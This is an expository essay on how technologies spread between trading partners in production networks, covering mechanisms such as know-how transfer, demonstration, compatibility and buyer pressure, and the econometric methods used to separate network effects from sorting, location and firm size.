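# How buyers and suppliers pass technologies to each other, and how strong the evidence is

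## How a technology can pass between a buyer and a supplier

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new tool or method from firm to firm. Economists have studied it at least since Zvi Griliches's 1957 article on hybrid corn. They usually explain its slowness by differences in how much firms gain from the technology, how early they hear about it, and how long they take to trust it. But what a firm's buyers and suppliers do may also affect when it adopts the technology.

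Suppose a carmaker installs a digital inspection system, software that works out which checks each car needs before it leaves the plant, and two years later its brake-parts supplier installs a similar system. Graser's *Artificial intelligence as a quality booster* describes a BMW pilot of such a system in Regensburg that covers about 1,400 vehicles a day. The supplier's decision has several possible explanations. The carmaker's engineers may have shown the supplier how to run the system, or the supplier may have seen the carmaker's fault rate drop and stopped doubting that it works. The two systems may exchange data, which makes the second more valuable once the first is running. The carmaker may have made the system a condition of the next contract, or the supplier may have bought a new measuring machine that happened to include the software. The carmaker may also have had nothing to do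 with the decision. Cameras may have become cheap enough for both firms, a neighbour may have told both about the technology, or firms that use modern technology may prefer to trade with each other. These last three explanations are hard to distinguish from real influence, and doing so requires separate methods.

Adoption here means a firm's first real use of a technology in its operations. Researchers seldom observe this directly, so they rely on job advertisements, survey answers, invoices or registrations, any of which can come before real use or without it. Diffusion is the spread of adoption across firms. A firm's trading partners are its direct buyers and direct suppliers, and a production network is the set of all such links in an economy. Upstream means towards suppliers, and downstream means towards buyers and final consumers. The inspection system in the example moved upstream,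 from the carmaker to the parts maker. If the carmaker's adoption caused the parts maker's, it did so through the network channel.

A parts maker can also gain from the carmaker's system without adopting anything. BMW and the parts maker Robert Bosch exchange data on steering gear and particle sensors through Catena-X, a shared data system for the car industry, and BMW Group reports that this helps detect anomalies up to four months earlier. A supplier that gets such a warning can scrap a bad batch sooner and pay fewer warranty claims, even if it has no inspection cameras. Performance figures are therefore poor evidence of adoption. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Supplier Networks To Learn Faster* reports 14% higher output per worker and 50% lower defects in suppliers' operations for Toyota than in their operations for Toyota's rivals, but these figures don't show which methods the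 suppliers adopted. Datasets with one adoption date per firm are also flawed, because a supplier may work in a new way for one buyer and in the old way for another.

### Information transfer

One way a technology passes between a buyer and a supplier is that one firm knows how to run it and the other learns how. A firm can find out in an afternoon that an inspection system exists, but it takes much longer to learn where to put the cameras, how to handle false alarms and whom to retrain, and little of this is in the manual. *Creating and managing a high-performance knowledge-sharing network* (Dyer and Nobeoka, 2000) examines how Toyota handles this with its parts makers. It distinguishes information, which can be conveyed in writing, from know-how, which mostly can't and so requires repeated contact between people.

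Toyota gave its suppliers a lot of this contact. In a 1992 survey of 38 direct suppliers, Dyer and Nobeoka found that Toyota staff visited to help an average of 4.2 times a year, for about three days each time. Toyota also transferred 120 to 130 employees a year to other firms, mostly suppliers, some for a few years and others permanently. It sent four to six consultants to Summit Polymers, an American maker of plastic interior parts, every day for three to four months, and support continued for over three years. Toyota hoped to finish each of its American projects in six months, but they all took at least eight months, and most took at least eighteen.

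Workers who change employer also carry know-how, and they often move to a buyer or supplier of their old employer. *Worker Mobility in Production Networks* (Cardoza, Grigoli and colleagues, 2024) matched tax and social security records for the Dominican Republic and followed 1.15 million job moves between 2012 and 2019. Of these, 18.4% went to a buyer or supplier of the old employer, although such pairs make up less than 0.1% of all pairs of firms. This is partly because big firms have many trading partners and many vacancies. Randomly reassigning workers to openings that suited their age, pay, industry, location and education accounted for just over half of the 18.4%. After a worker moved between trading partners, trade between the two firms rose by almost 20% over four years, relative to other trading pairs. When asked why they hire from buyers and suppliers, manufacturers most often named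 specialised knowledge of their inputs or products. These findings don't measure technology, but they show that people who could carry a tool's know-how move between trading partners, in similar numbers upstream and downstream.

Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, studied Chinese carmakers that ran joint ventures with foreign ones. Where a joint venture's cars scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of quality, such as engine quality, the domestic partner's own models scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on the same measure than other domestic models did. This resemblance built up over years, and it was stronger where more workers moved between the firms and where the firms shared more suppliers. The firms were linked by ownership rather than trade, so the result is only indirect evidence about trade,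 but it suggests that a supplier serving two carmakers can carry methods from one to the other.

Under information transfer, a technology can move up or down the supply chain, from whichever side knows more. The transfer should take months or years. The partners that respond should be those with engineers on site or former colleagues on the payroll, not necessarily those with the largest orders. They must also already know enough to use what they hear. Toyota at first put strong and weak American suppliers in the same study groups, but in 1996 it regrouped them by skill because explaining the basics to the weaker suppliers kept holding up the stronger ones.

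### Demonstration

A firm may understand a technology and still doubt that it will be profitable. Suppose the inspection system costs 100 and returns 180 if it works in the parts maker's plant, but nothing if it doesn't. If the parts maker thinks success is 50% likely, it expects a return of 0.5 × 180 = 90 and doesn't buy. Then a trading partner installs one, and it works. The parts maker raises its estimate to 70%, which raises the expected return to 0.7 × 180 = 126, so it buys, though neither the system nor its price has changed.

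In this example, the firm adopts once its belief that the system would work for it passes 100/180, or about 56%. By Bayes' rule, a partner's success raises that belief from 50% to 70% if the success is 7/3 times as likely when the system would work for the observing firm as when it would not. The same evidence raises a more sceptical firm's belief from 30% to only 50%, so that firm still waits. A second, independent success would raise its belief to 70%, so a more sceptical firm needs to see more partners succeed before it adopts.

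A partner's success with a technology is stronger evidence the more alike the two firms are. Success in a carmaker's assembly hall, for example, is weak evidence that a technology will work in a foundry. One American plant manager told Dyer and Nobeoka that visits to other suppliers produced more useful ideas than visits to Toyota's own plants, because the suppliers' operations were more like the manager's own. Toyota deliberately made use of this by having its consultants help suppliers free of charge, on condition that the suppliers let other companies come and see the results.

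Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, gives a more general version, in which payoffs vary by degree instead of being all or nothing. After $n$ observed results with average $\bar{x}$, a potential adopter's estimate of the payoff is

$$\frac{n\bar{x} + \tau\mu_0}{n + \tau},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the starting belief and $\tau$ is how many observations that belief counts for. A potential adopter holds out longer if its first guess was gloomy, if $\tau$ is large, if the technology would barely pay anyway, or if it sees few other users' results.

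Demonstration can work in either direction along the supply chain, but only after the partner's results become visible. It also implies that a partner's failure should put firms off the technology, which information transfer implies only weakly or not at all.

### Compatibility

Some tools are worth more to a firm when its buyers or suppliers have them too. Suppose the inspection system again costs 100, but its benefit is now certain. The benefit is 80 to a firm whose partners have nothing similar, plus 15 for each partner that has adopted the system, because the two can then swap fault data without retyping it. The firm would get 80 with no adopting partners, 95 with one and 110 with two, so it waits until two partners have adopted.

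Firms that wait for their trading partners to adopt a technology can wait forever. Suppose three firms all trade with each other. If all three adopt, each has two adopting partners and makes a net gain of 10. If none has adopted, any firm that adopts alone loses 20, so none does. Both situations are stable. A promise to adopt together or a price cut may break the deadlock. At a price of 80, every firm adopts at once, whatever its partners do. This example shows why *Dual-Channel Technology Diffusion* includes coordination, along with information and compatibility, among the reasons partners adopt alike.

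Compatible technology benefits both the buyer and the supplier, so adoption by either can encourage the other to adopt. For a similar reason, the model in *Dual-Channel Technology Diffusion* (2025) treats a supply link as mutual even though goods flow only one way. If compatibility drives adoption, several connected firms should adopt in quick succession after long periods with little adoption. Adoption should also depend on the standard, because a partner that installs a rival system with a different data format gives the firm no compatibility benefit.

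Compatibility and demonstration are easy to confuse, because in both a firm waits for its partners. Young looks for the difference in the shape of the adoption curve. Let $p$ be the share of the population that has adopted, $F$ the share whose threshold for adopting has been passed, and $\lambda$ how promptly they then act. If what counts is how many others have adopted, as with compatibility, the speed of adoption is

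$$\dot{p} = \lambda\,[F(p) - p].$$

If what counts is the results that adopters have piled up so far, $p$ inside the bracket gives way to its running total $r(t) = \int_0^t p(s)\,ds$:

$$\dot{p} = \lambda\,[F(r) - p].$$

A learning process of this kind always slows down at first. On day one there are no results to look at, the only takers are those who needed no persuading, and their number dwindles before the evidence builds up. A threshold process can instead take off from the start, faster than exponentially. In Young's third type, contagion, mere contact with an adopter is enough, and growth there cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted. These are neat results, but Young derives them for a large population that mixes at random. In a fixed network the curve also depends on who is connected to whom, which is rather the point with buyers and suppliers, so I would not lean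 on curve shapes

 alone to tell the mechanisms apart.

### Buyer pressure

In the compatibility example, a buyer may also have reason to push its suppliers to adopt. Suppose the carmaker has three parts makers that trade with nobody else who could use the system. If all four firms adopt at a cost of 100 each, the carmaker gets 80 + 3 × 15 = 125 and gains 25. Each parts maker has only one adopting partner, so it gets 95 and loses 5. Without pressure or payment, the parts makers refuse. The carmaker could pay each of them 5 and still gain 10, or it could threaten to buy elsewhere. The threat works on any parts maker that earns more than 5 from the carmaker's orders, so a supplier may adopt a technology that is worth less to it than it costs.

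Catena-X is a current case in which carmakers both pressure suppliers to adopt a technology and help them do so. BMW Group's *On the way to a digitally connected supply chain with Catena-X* (2025) presents the system as a common data language for the industry, which is a compatibility argument. Volkswagen's head of procurement, in remarks that Catena-X published, said the company will require suppliers to commit to the system in new contracts and will support them in doing so. BMW has made registration a compulsory step in supplier qualification since April 2025, according to Auto Innovations' *Digital supply chain standards for the automotive industry*. Nicolai Martin, BMW's board member for purchasing, told Manufacturing Digital (2026) that suppliers who want to secure their business have to be "data-ready", and that BMW helps very small ones get there. Registration does not amount to adoption,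 since a supplier can register and keep sending spreadsheets.

Toyota addressed that problem by writing down the changes it had asked each supplier to make and later checking that the supplier had made them.

This kind of pressure runs from buyer to supplier, though a dominant supplier could in principle press its buyers in the same way. Adoption should cluster around deadlines and contract renewals. The suppliers that respond should be those that depend most on the buyer, including some that lose by adopting the technology. They should do the minimum and stop if the buyer loses interest.

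### Technology built into a purchased input

A technology can pass downstream, from supplier to buyer, as part of a product. For example, a maker of measuring machines adds inspection software to its new model, and a parts maker gets the software when it replaces an old machine, without anyone there having weighed the software's merits. The timing depends on the supplier's release dates and the buyer's replacement cycle, and the technology reaches firms that buy that product but not similar firms that buy another. AI features in purchased office software spread this way. A firm that bought the machine for its speed and never switched on the software has not adopted the software, because adoption depends on use.

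Buying a technology as part of another product can also lead a buyer to purchase it directly. In 1967 American computer makers bought no semiconductors directly. They bought electronic components from firms that used semiconductors to make them. As integrated circuits took over in the early 1970s, computer makers began to buy semiconductors themselves, and they appear as direct buyers in the 1972 statistics.

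### Inputs that suppliers already use

The computer example comes from *Input Diffusion and the Evolution of Production Networks* (2014), in which Carvalho and Voigtländer asked whether American producers tend to adopt inputs that their suppliers already use. Their main data cover 358 sectors and come from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, at roughly five-year intervals from 1967 to 2002. They count a sector as adopting an input when it buys from another sector for the first time. This is narrower than adopting a technology in general, and it describes whole industries, so the first firm to buy semiconductors may not have had a supplier that used them.

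The simplest measure of distance counts the supply links between two sectors. Makers of X-ray equipment bought no batteries in 1967, but one of their supplying sectors did, which puts batteries at distance two. X-ray makers were buying batteries by 1977, but cigarette makers, at distance four, never did. Across all pairs at distance two in 1967, 22% had begun to trade directly by 2002, against 9% at distance three. Many of these purchases were one-offs. If only purchases of at least $1 million over at least 15 years are counted, the 22% falls to 4.9%, which is still above the figure for longer distances.

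Carvalho and Voigtländer used a finer measure of distance for their main estimates, which accounts for how much of each input a sector buys. If an input makes up a share $s$ of a sector's spending on inputs, the distance between the two is $1/s$, and distances add up along the shortest route. For example, if computer makers spent 10% of their input budget on components, and component makers spent 20% of theirs on semiconductors, the distance from computers to semiconductors would be 10 + 5 = 15. When an input was one standard deviation closer, a sector was a third to a half more likely to adopt it in any five-year period. The absolute increase was modest, around 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points depending on the statistical model, because sectors rarely adopt any given input. Recent productivity growth in the sector that makes the input had a much smaller effect, a tenth of a percentage point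 or less.

An industry's distance from a technology, measured by following sales forward, had almost no power to predict adoption in these data. For example, rubber goes into tyres and tyres go into cars, so car making is close to rubber by this measure, but rubber producers do not start buying cars as an input. If neighbouring industries merely resembled each other, distance in both directions should have predicted adoption. The pattern instead runs from a supplier's use to a buyer's use, which fits information transfer, compatibility or built-in technology, and does not look like buyer pressure.

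Carvalho and Voigtländer repeated the exercise with listed American firms, which must name any buyer that accounts for more than 10% of their revenue. A firm was 2.85 percentage points more likely to become a major buyer from another firm if one of its suppliers had already been a major buyer from that firm. Carvalho and Voigtländer rightly call this part exploratory, because only about 1,200 of 14.5 million pairs were two links apart, and a link that appears new may be an old one that has just passed 10%. Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues (2026), in *Firm-level production networks*, compared such partial data with complete records from Ecuador and Hungary and found that missing links bias measurements of several important properties of the network.

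Carvalho and Voigtländer offer three explanations for their result. Sectors closely linked by trade may use similar production processes, so that each other's inputs fit; they may be located near each other; or their people may talk more. Accounting for the distance between firms' headquarters barely changed the firm-level estimate, which counts against the geographic explanation. They could not distinguish between the other two. They also could not rule out that something else drove both the trade links and the purchases, because no outside event had rearranged the links in their data.

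## Telling a trading-partner effect from location, industry and firm traits

All research on trade links and technology faces the difficulty that Carvalho and Voigtländer met. Trading partners resemble each other in many ways, so finding that they adopt the same technology at about the same time is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

### Why partners adopt alike without influence

The carmaker and its brake-parts maker may both have reacted to a common shock, an event that leads both firms to adopt a technology without either influencing the other. A fall in camera prices or a new rule on safety records could do this. If the carmaker takes one year to react and the small supplier takes three, the data will look as if the technology had passed upstream from the carmaker to the supplier.

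Similar firms tend to trade with each other, which is called sorting, and its effect on adoption can take years to appear. A carmaker with tidy production data prefers suppliers that can send tidy data back. When inspection software comes on the market years later, both firms buy it because their data is already tidy enough to use it. Firms may sort on traits that no dataset records, such as a plant manager's enthusiasm for new technology.

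Location can also explain why both firms adopt, because a parts maker may well have built its plant near the carmaker's. The two firms then share consultants, a technical college and neighbours whose installations they can visit. If the parts maker learned about the cameras from the printing works next door, it was influenced through the spatial channel and would have adopted them even if it had never supplied the carmaker. Neighbours also hire from the same labour market, so when a local university starts to train machine-vision engineers, both firms can staff a system that neither could run before. This is a particular problem for studies that measure adoption by job advertisements. Hiring from a shared labour market differs from the job moves between trading partners that Cardoza and colleagues tracked.

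Firm size is the most serious confounder in practice. Large firms tend to adopt a system early because they can spread its cost over more output and employ more people who can run it. They also have more trading partners, so they tend to have more partners that are adopters. Firms with more adopting partners will therefore be more likely to adopt, even if no firm influences another.

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, distinguished such correlated effects from two kinds of real influence: endogenous effects, which come from what the partner does (here, adopting the technology), and contextual effects, which come from the partner's characteristics. For example, a carmaker with strong engineers may make its suppliers better at handling any new technology, even one the carmaker hasn't adopted. If the effect is purely contextual, a government subsidy for the carmaker's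 inspection system won't lead suppliers to adopt it too.

### Influence in both directions

Even if a researcher rules out every correlated effect, the carmaker's adoption may encourage the parts maker's and vice versa, which makes it hard to measure either influence separately. Manski called this the reflection problem.

A little algebra shows how bad it is. Take groups of firms in which everyone trades with everyone. Let $y$ be a firm's propensity to adopt, $z$ the skill of its engineers, and $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{z}$ the averages for its group, counting the firm itself. Leaving out chance, suppose that

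$$y = \beta\bar{y} + \gamma z + \delta\bar{z},$$

so that $\beta$ is the endogenous effect and $\delta$ the contextual one. Averaging both sides over the group gives $\bar{y} = (\gamma+\delta)\bar{z}/(1-\beta)$. Putting this back into the equation gives

$$y = \gamma z + \frac{\beta\gamma+\delta}{1-\beta}\,\bar{z}.$$

With data of this kind, we can estimate $\gamma$ and the fraction in front of $\bar{z}$, but no amount of it will separate $\beta$ from $\delta$. If $\gamma$ and the fraction are both 0.5, for example, $\beta$ could be 0.5 and $\delta$ zero, which would mean that partners' adoption matters a great deal and their engineers' skill has no direct effect. But $\beta$ could also be zero and $\delta$ 0.5, in which case their engineers' skill has a large direct effect and their adoption has none.

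An earlier version, Manski (1991), shows that a researcher who doesn't already know which people or firms form each other's reference group can't infer the groups from behaviour, or even establish that influence exists. Manski thought this was why economists who regarded social influence as spurious and sociologists who regarded it as fundamental could go on disagreeing.

Records of supply links help with both problems. They provide a reference group, although the firms that a parts maker trades with are not quite the same as the firms it watches. Trading partners also don't form closed groups, since the parts maker's other buyers may never deal with the carmaker's other suppliers. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, showed that such gaps are usually enough to separate $\beta$ from $\delta$, provided that correlated effects are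 absent or shared by everyone in the network, which is a strong assumption for firms.

### The standard regression

Most studies start by trying to hold the correlated effects constant. With small variations, they estimate

$$A_{it} = \beta N_{i,t-1} + \theta S_{i,t-1} + \gamma' X_{i,t-1} + \alpha_i + \lambda_{srt} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $A_{it}$ is 1 if firm $i$ has adopted by year $t$ and 0 if it hasn't. $N_{i,t-1}$ is its exposure to adopting partners the year before, often weighted by trade:

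$$N_{i,t-1} = \sum_j w_{ij}A_{j,t-1},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is partner $j$'s share of firm $i$'s trade. If the parts maker makes 60% of its sales to a carmaker that has adopted and the rest to firms that haven't, its exposure to adopting buyers is 0.6. With $\beta = 0.05$, that exposure raises its chance of having adopted by 3 percentage points.

$S_{i,t-1}$ is the corresponding exposure to nearby firms, such as the share of firms within 20 kilometres that have adopted the technology, whether or not they trade with firm $i$. $X_{i,t-1}$ holds characteristics that change over time, such as size and workforce skills. The firm effect $\alpha_i$ is a separate constant for each firm, and $\lambda_{srt}$ is one for each combination of industry $s$, region $r$ and year $t$. The error term $\varepsilon_{it}$ contains everything else.

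Firm effects limit the comparison to changes within the same firm. If the parts maker has always had good managers and always traded with well-run carmakers, $\alpha_i$ absorbs that, but it doesn't absorb traits that change over time. Suppose a new plant manager arrives in 2021, replaces two old-fashioned suppliers with modern ones and orders cameras in 2022. The firm's exposure rose before it adopted the cameras, but the suppliers didn't influence that decision. The firm effect also doesn't absorb the lasting traits of the firm's partners once the firm changes partners. In their survey *Peer Effects in Networks*, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2019) found that the few existing studies with repeated observations left out these partner traits, and considered this a potentially important limitation.

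A regression with industry-by-region-by-year effects compares Bavarian parts makers in 2022 only with each other. This removes the effects of a national price fall, a new rule for the industry, a regional subsidy or a jump in local engineers' pay, as long as they affect all these firms alike. It does not remove shocks that affect only some of the firms and follow trade links. For example, if inspection software becomes cheaper only for electric-car brakes, the change affects carmakers that build electric cars and the parts makers that supply them. An industry code for "motor vehicle parts" is too broad to separate those suppliers from other parts makers.

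These effects can also remove too much. If every parts maker in a region sells mainly to the same carmaker, the carmaker's adoption exposes all of them in the same year, and $\lambda_{srt}$ absorbs the effect under study. A cell that contains only one firm contributes nothing to the estimate. So when an estimate shrinks after a researcher adds finer cells, the network channel may not exist, or the finer cells may have removed the evidence for it.

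Incomplete location data make it harder for the nearby-firm term, $S$, to separate the spatial channel from the network channel. Company registers often list only one address for a firm with several plants, so $S$ misses some of the firm's real neighbours. Because trading partners tend to be near each other, the estimate for the trading-partner term, $N$, then includes effects of the neighbours that $S$ misses.

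Poor measures of size and skill can also create a false partner effect. Averaging reduces noise, so the average for ten partners can be more accurate than the figure for the firm itself. If firms tend to resemble their partners, that average is a decent proxy for the firm's own true skill, and the estimated partner effect will include some of the effect of that skill. Bramoullé and colleagues take this point from the economist Joshua Angrist and think it may be a first-order problem in many settings. Adding controls can also remove part of a real partner effect. If the carmaker's adoption led the parts maker to hire engineers, holding the number of engineers constant removes the part of the effect that came through hiring.

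Even a perfect estimate of $\beta$ would not identify the mechanism behind it, because different mechanisms can produce the same regression. This limits what one can predict from the estimate. For example, $\beta$ might be 0.2 and a subsidy might directly raise every firm's propensity to adopt by 10 points. If a partner's adoption makes the technology more valuable, as with compatible systems, the total rise is $10/(1-0.2) = 12.5$ points once partners respond to each other. If firms merely dislike differing from their partners, the total rise is still 10 points, because the subsidy moves all firms equally and creates no new differences between them.

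### Lags, placebo partners and fixed links

The regression uses last year's exposure because this year's adoption can't have caused it. This rules out the simplest form of reflection, but a firm's plans can still influence its partners' earlier adoption. For example, a parts maker may announce in 2021 that it will install cameras in 2022, and the carmaker may install them first. Using lagged exposure also doesn't solve the problem of a common shock to which large firms respond sooner.

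One check is to add next year's exposure, meaning partners' future adoption, to the regression. An estimate near zero makes a shared cause less likely. A positive estimate suggests a shared cause, but it is hard to interpret because a firm that adopts today may also persuade its partners to adopt next year.

Placebo partners are a more direct test of whether the trade link matters. For each real partner, the researcher finds a firm of the same industry, region and size that does not trade with the firm being studied, then recalculates exposure using these lookalikes. If complete exposure to real partners goes with a 5-point rise in adoption, and complete exposure to lookalikes goes with a 4-point rise, trading can plausibly explain at most a small part of the 5 points. If exposure to lookalikes goes with no rise, the evidence for a network channel is much stronger but still not conclusive,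 because firms choose their partners. The carmaker had some reason to pick its supplier over the lookalike, and that reason may also explain why the carmaker and the supplier both later adopted the technology.

In their survey, Bramoullé and colleagues recommend a test for hidden sorting that Goldsmith-Pinkham and Imbens devised for friendships. If people choose friends for both recorded and unrecorded similarities, then friends whose recorded traits differ greatly should be unusually alike in their unrecorded ones. The test therefore checks whether the unexplained parts of two friends' behaviour are more similar when their recorded traits are further apart. Bramoullé and colleagues would like this check to become routine, though nobody had yet worked out its statistical properties. I expect it to work poorly for supply chains, where a foundry and a carmaker trade precisely because they do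 different things.

Researchers can also use the links firms had before the technology arrived, for example by computing a firm's exposure in 2018 to 2022 from its 2015 partners. The new plant manager who switches to modern suppliers in 2021 then no longer creates a false effect. This method doesn't remove the effect of sorting that took place before 2015. The links also become outdated, and counting exposure to firms that the parts maker stopped dealing with in 2017 will usually dilute the estimate. Keeping only links that last the whole period avoids this problem but introduces a new selection bias, since partners whose technologies fit together may be more likely to stay together.

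### Event studies with staggered dates

An event study compares firms that have experienced a dated event, such as a partner's adoption, with firms that have not, in each year before and after the event. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that average adoption in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. If so, the gap that opens afterwards is the event's effect.

Partners adopt in different years, which causes a problem that economists long underestimated. The usual regression with firm and year effects partly uses firms exposed early as a comparison for firms exposed later. Suppose a partner's adoption raises a firm's chance of having adopted by 2 percentage points in the first year, 6 by the second and 12 by the third, because know-how takes time to pass on. One group of firms is first exposed in 2018 and another in 2020. Between 2019 and 2020, the early group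 gains 6 points, from 6 to 12, and the late group gains 2. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 2 − 6 = −4 points for the 2020 exposure, when the true effect is +2. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a synthesis of this literature, calls such comparisons with already-treated units "forbidden".

Callaway and Sant'Anna, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), avoid them by estimating a separate effect for each cohort and year:

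$$ATT(g,t) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_t(g) - Y_t(\infty) \mid G = g\right].$$

Here $G = g$ denotes the firms first exposed in year $g$, $Y_t(g)$ is their outcome in year $t$, and $Y_t(\infty)$ is what their outcome would have been without exposure. Researchers can't observe $Y_t(\infty)$ for these firms after exposure, so they assume it would have changed by as much as the average outcome of firms that are still unexposed. If adoption in the 2018 cohort rises from 10% in 2017 to 25% in 2020, while adoption among unexposed firms rises from 8% to 11%, then $ATT(2018, 2020)$ is 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points. Researchers can average these estimates across cohorts by the number of years since exposure. The method also works if parallel trends hold only among firms with the same recorded characteristics.

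None of this makes the partner's adoption random. If the carmaker installed cameras in 2018 because it was moving to electric models, its brake supplier was probably retooling that year too. The estimate would then be wrong even if the two groups had moved in parallel up to 2017. A firm with ten suppliers can also be exposed ten times, once as each supplier adopts. If the researcher dates exposure from the first adoption, the later estimates mix its effect with those of the next nine. And as a technology spreads, the firms that still have no adopting partner are increasingly unusual, mostly small firms with very few partners.

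### Partners of partners

An alternative to comparing dates is to look for what economists call an instrument, something that pushed the partner to adopt and could affect the firm only through that adoption. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin found that the network itself can provide instruments.

Their simplest example is a line of students, each influenced only by the neighbour on the left. Put firms in the line instead: a foundry sells to the parts maker, which sells to the carmaker, and each firm is influenced only by its supplier. Let $x$ be a government training grant. Then

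$$y_i = \alpha + \beta y_{i-1} + \gamma x_i + \delta x_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where firm $i-1$ supplies firm $i$. A grant to the foundry changes the parts maker's adoption by $\delta + \beta\gamma$: $\delta$ directly, and $\beta\gamma$ because it makes the foundry itself more likely to adopt. The grant can reach the carmaker only through the parts maker, so it changes the carmaker's adoption by $\beta(\delta + \beta\gamma)$. Dividing the carmaker's change by the parts maker's gives $\beta$. If the grant raises the parts maker's chance of adopting by 20 points and the carmaker's by 4, $\beta$ is 0.2.

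The division fails if $\delta + \beta\gamma$ is zero, and gives unstable estimates if it is close to zero. A more likely problem is that the foundry also sells castings directly to the carmaker, so the grant can affect the carmaker without going through the supplier. The grant may also reach the carmaker through a firm missing from the data. Suppose the carmaker has two suppliers that both buy from the foundry, the grant raises adoption by 20 points in each, and each one-point rise in a supplier's adoption raises the carmaker's by 0.1 points. The carmaker's adoption again rises by 4 points. A researcher who sees only one of the suppliers divides 4 by 20 and gets 0.2, twice the true figure. Bramoullé and colleagues report a proof by Chandrasekhar and Lewis that instruments of this kind are generally invalid when the researcher observes only a sample of the network.

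De Giorgi, Frederiksen and Pistaferri studied how coworkers affect a family's spending. To avoid hidden ties, they used shocks at the firms where the coworkers' *spouses* work. It's harder to think of an equivalent for firms, which can usually buy from anyone.

The grants must also be unrelated to whatever else makes firms adopt. Giving grants to every firm in one valley doesn't meet this condition, because the foundry and the carmaker may both be there. If a lottery awards the grants, the method works even when firms chose their partners for hidden reasons, as long as the grants don't change who trades with whom. According to the same survey, this holds when exposure is measured as the share of partners with a grant, but can fail when it is measured as the number. Even in a fair lottery, firms with more partners tend to have more winners among them.

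### Recentred exposure

*Nonrandom Exposure to Exogenous Shocks* (Borusyak and Hull, 2023) turned that last point into a general method. A firm's exposure also depends on how many suppliers it has and which ones, so exposure is not purely random even if suppliers adopt at random.

Suppose each supplier adopts with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and a firm counts as exposed if at least one of its suppliers has adopted. A firm with one supplier has a 10% chance of exposure, while a firm with ten has a chance of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

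Now suppose there are 1,000 firms of each kind and suppliers have no influence. The well-connected firms are larger, and 40% of them adopt the technology for their own reasons, compared with 10% of the poorly connected firms. About 651 well-connected firms and 100 poorly connected ones are exposed, and 36% of them adopt it. Among the 349 well-connected and 900 poorly connected firms that are not exposed, 18% do. The raw comparison shows an 18-point difference even though suppliers have no effect, because it mostly compares well-connected firms with poorly connected ones.

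Recentred exposure is actual exposure minus the exposure a firm would have had on average by chance:

| Number of suppliers | Expected exposure | Recentred, with an adopter | Recentred, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.65 |

A firm with an adopter among its ten suppliers has a recentred exposure of only 0.35, because having one was fairly likely, while a firm whose only supplier is an adopter has 0.90. Recentred exposure averages zero for each kind of firm, so well-connected firms no longer tend to have higher exposure, and the false 18-point effect in the example disappears. Controlling for expected exposure in the regression achieves much the same result.

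No short formula works for a real network, so the researcher redraws the list of adopters many times, recomputes every firm's exposure each time, and takes the average. Borusyak and Hull (2020), the working-paper version, demonstrates the procedure on Chinese high-speed rail, where 83 lines opened between 2007 and 2016. Across 275 prefectures, employment grew faster where the new lines had improved access to other markets more, with an elasticity of 0.23. Taken at face value, this would imply that the railways caused almost half of average employment growth. Borusyak and Hull then shuffled the opened lines with 66 others that were planned but unfinished, swapping only lines that linked the same number of prefectures, and did this 999 times. After they removed the expected gain in access, the elasticity fell to 0.08 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, because employment had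 grown where lines were planned, whether or not they had opened.

Firm effects in the standard regression solve this problem only if a firm's expected exposure stays the same over time, and it doesn't when a technology is spreading. When the share of adopting suppliers rises from 2% to 10%, the chance of exposure rises by 8 points for a firm with one supplier and by 47 points, from 18% to 65%, for a firm with ten. Exposure would therefore rise faster for well-connected firms even if each firm were compared only with itself. Measuring exposure as the share of a firm's suppliers that have adopted avoids the problem in this simple case, because the expected share is 10% for both kinds of firm. The problem returns when some suppliers are more likely to adopt than others, as large ones usually are.

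Recentring works only if the redrawing is realistic. Borusyak and Hull call this the key challenge when no true randomisation took place, and it is severe for technology adoption because suppliers choose whether to adopt. Researchers can usually do no better than shuffle adoption among suppliers of the same industry, size and region. Suppose half the suppliers in such a group are modern and adopt with probability 0.18, while the other half are old-fashioned and adopt with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.1. If modern firms buy only from modern suppliers, a modern firm with ten of them has an 86% chance of exposure, while an old-fashioned firm with ten old-fashioned suppliers has an 18% chance. Shuffling gives both firms an expected exposure of 65%, and subtracting that leaves the modern firms at +0.21 on average and the old-fashioned firms at −0.47. The recentred measure therefore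 still reflects the sorting of modern firms to modern suppliers. Recentring removes the bias that comes from a firm's position in the network, but it cannot make the suppliers' decisions random.

When one large supplier adopts a technology, thousands of its buyers become exposed on the same day. Ordinary margins of error can then be far too narrow, because those buyers are not independent pieces of evidence. A researcher can use the same redrawing to test whether there is any effect at all, by computing the estimate for each shuffled list of adopters and seeing how often chance alone produces one as large as the real estimate.

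Some studies now combine these designs. *Technology spillovers, diffusion and rivalry in firm networks*, by Bilgin, Faia and Ottaviano, uses staggered event studies, pre-existing links and recentring. Combining them is sensible because each has different weaknesses, but none of the three accounts for a shock that reaches a particular buyer and its supplier in the same year.

### Where the links come from

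All of these methods need a record of who trades with whom, and researchers have three main sources. One is the disclosures by listed American firms that Carvalho and Voigtländer used, which are free and go back decades. Because of the 10% reporting threshold, however, a supplier that sells 8% of its output to each of twelve buyers may appear to have no buyers. Most of the recorded links are between small suppliers and very large buyers, so these data are better for studying buyer pressure than for studying how suppliers learn from one another's customers.

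Commercial databases such as FactSet Revere add links from other material that companies publish. They cover many countries, but these links are recorded because someone thought them worth announcing or reporting. Well-known firms, and quite possibly technologically advanced ones, are therefore likely to have more recorded partners than other firms with the same number of actual partners.

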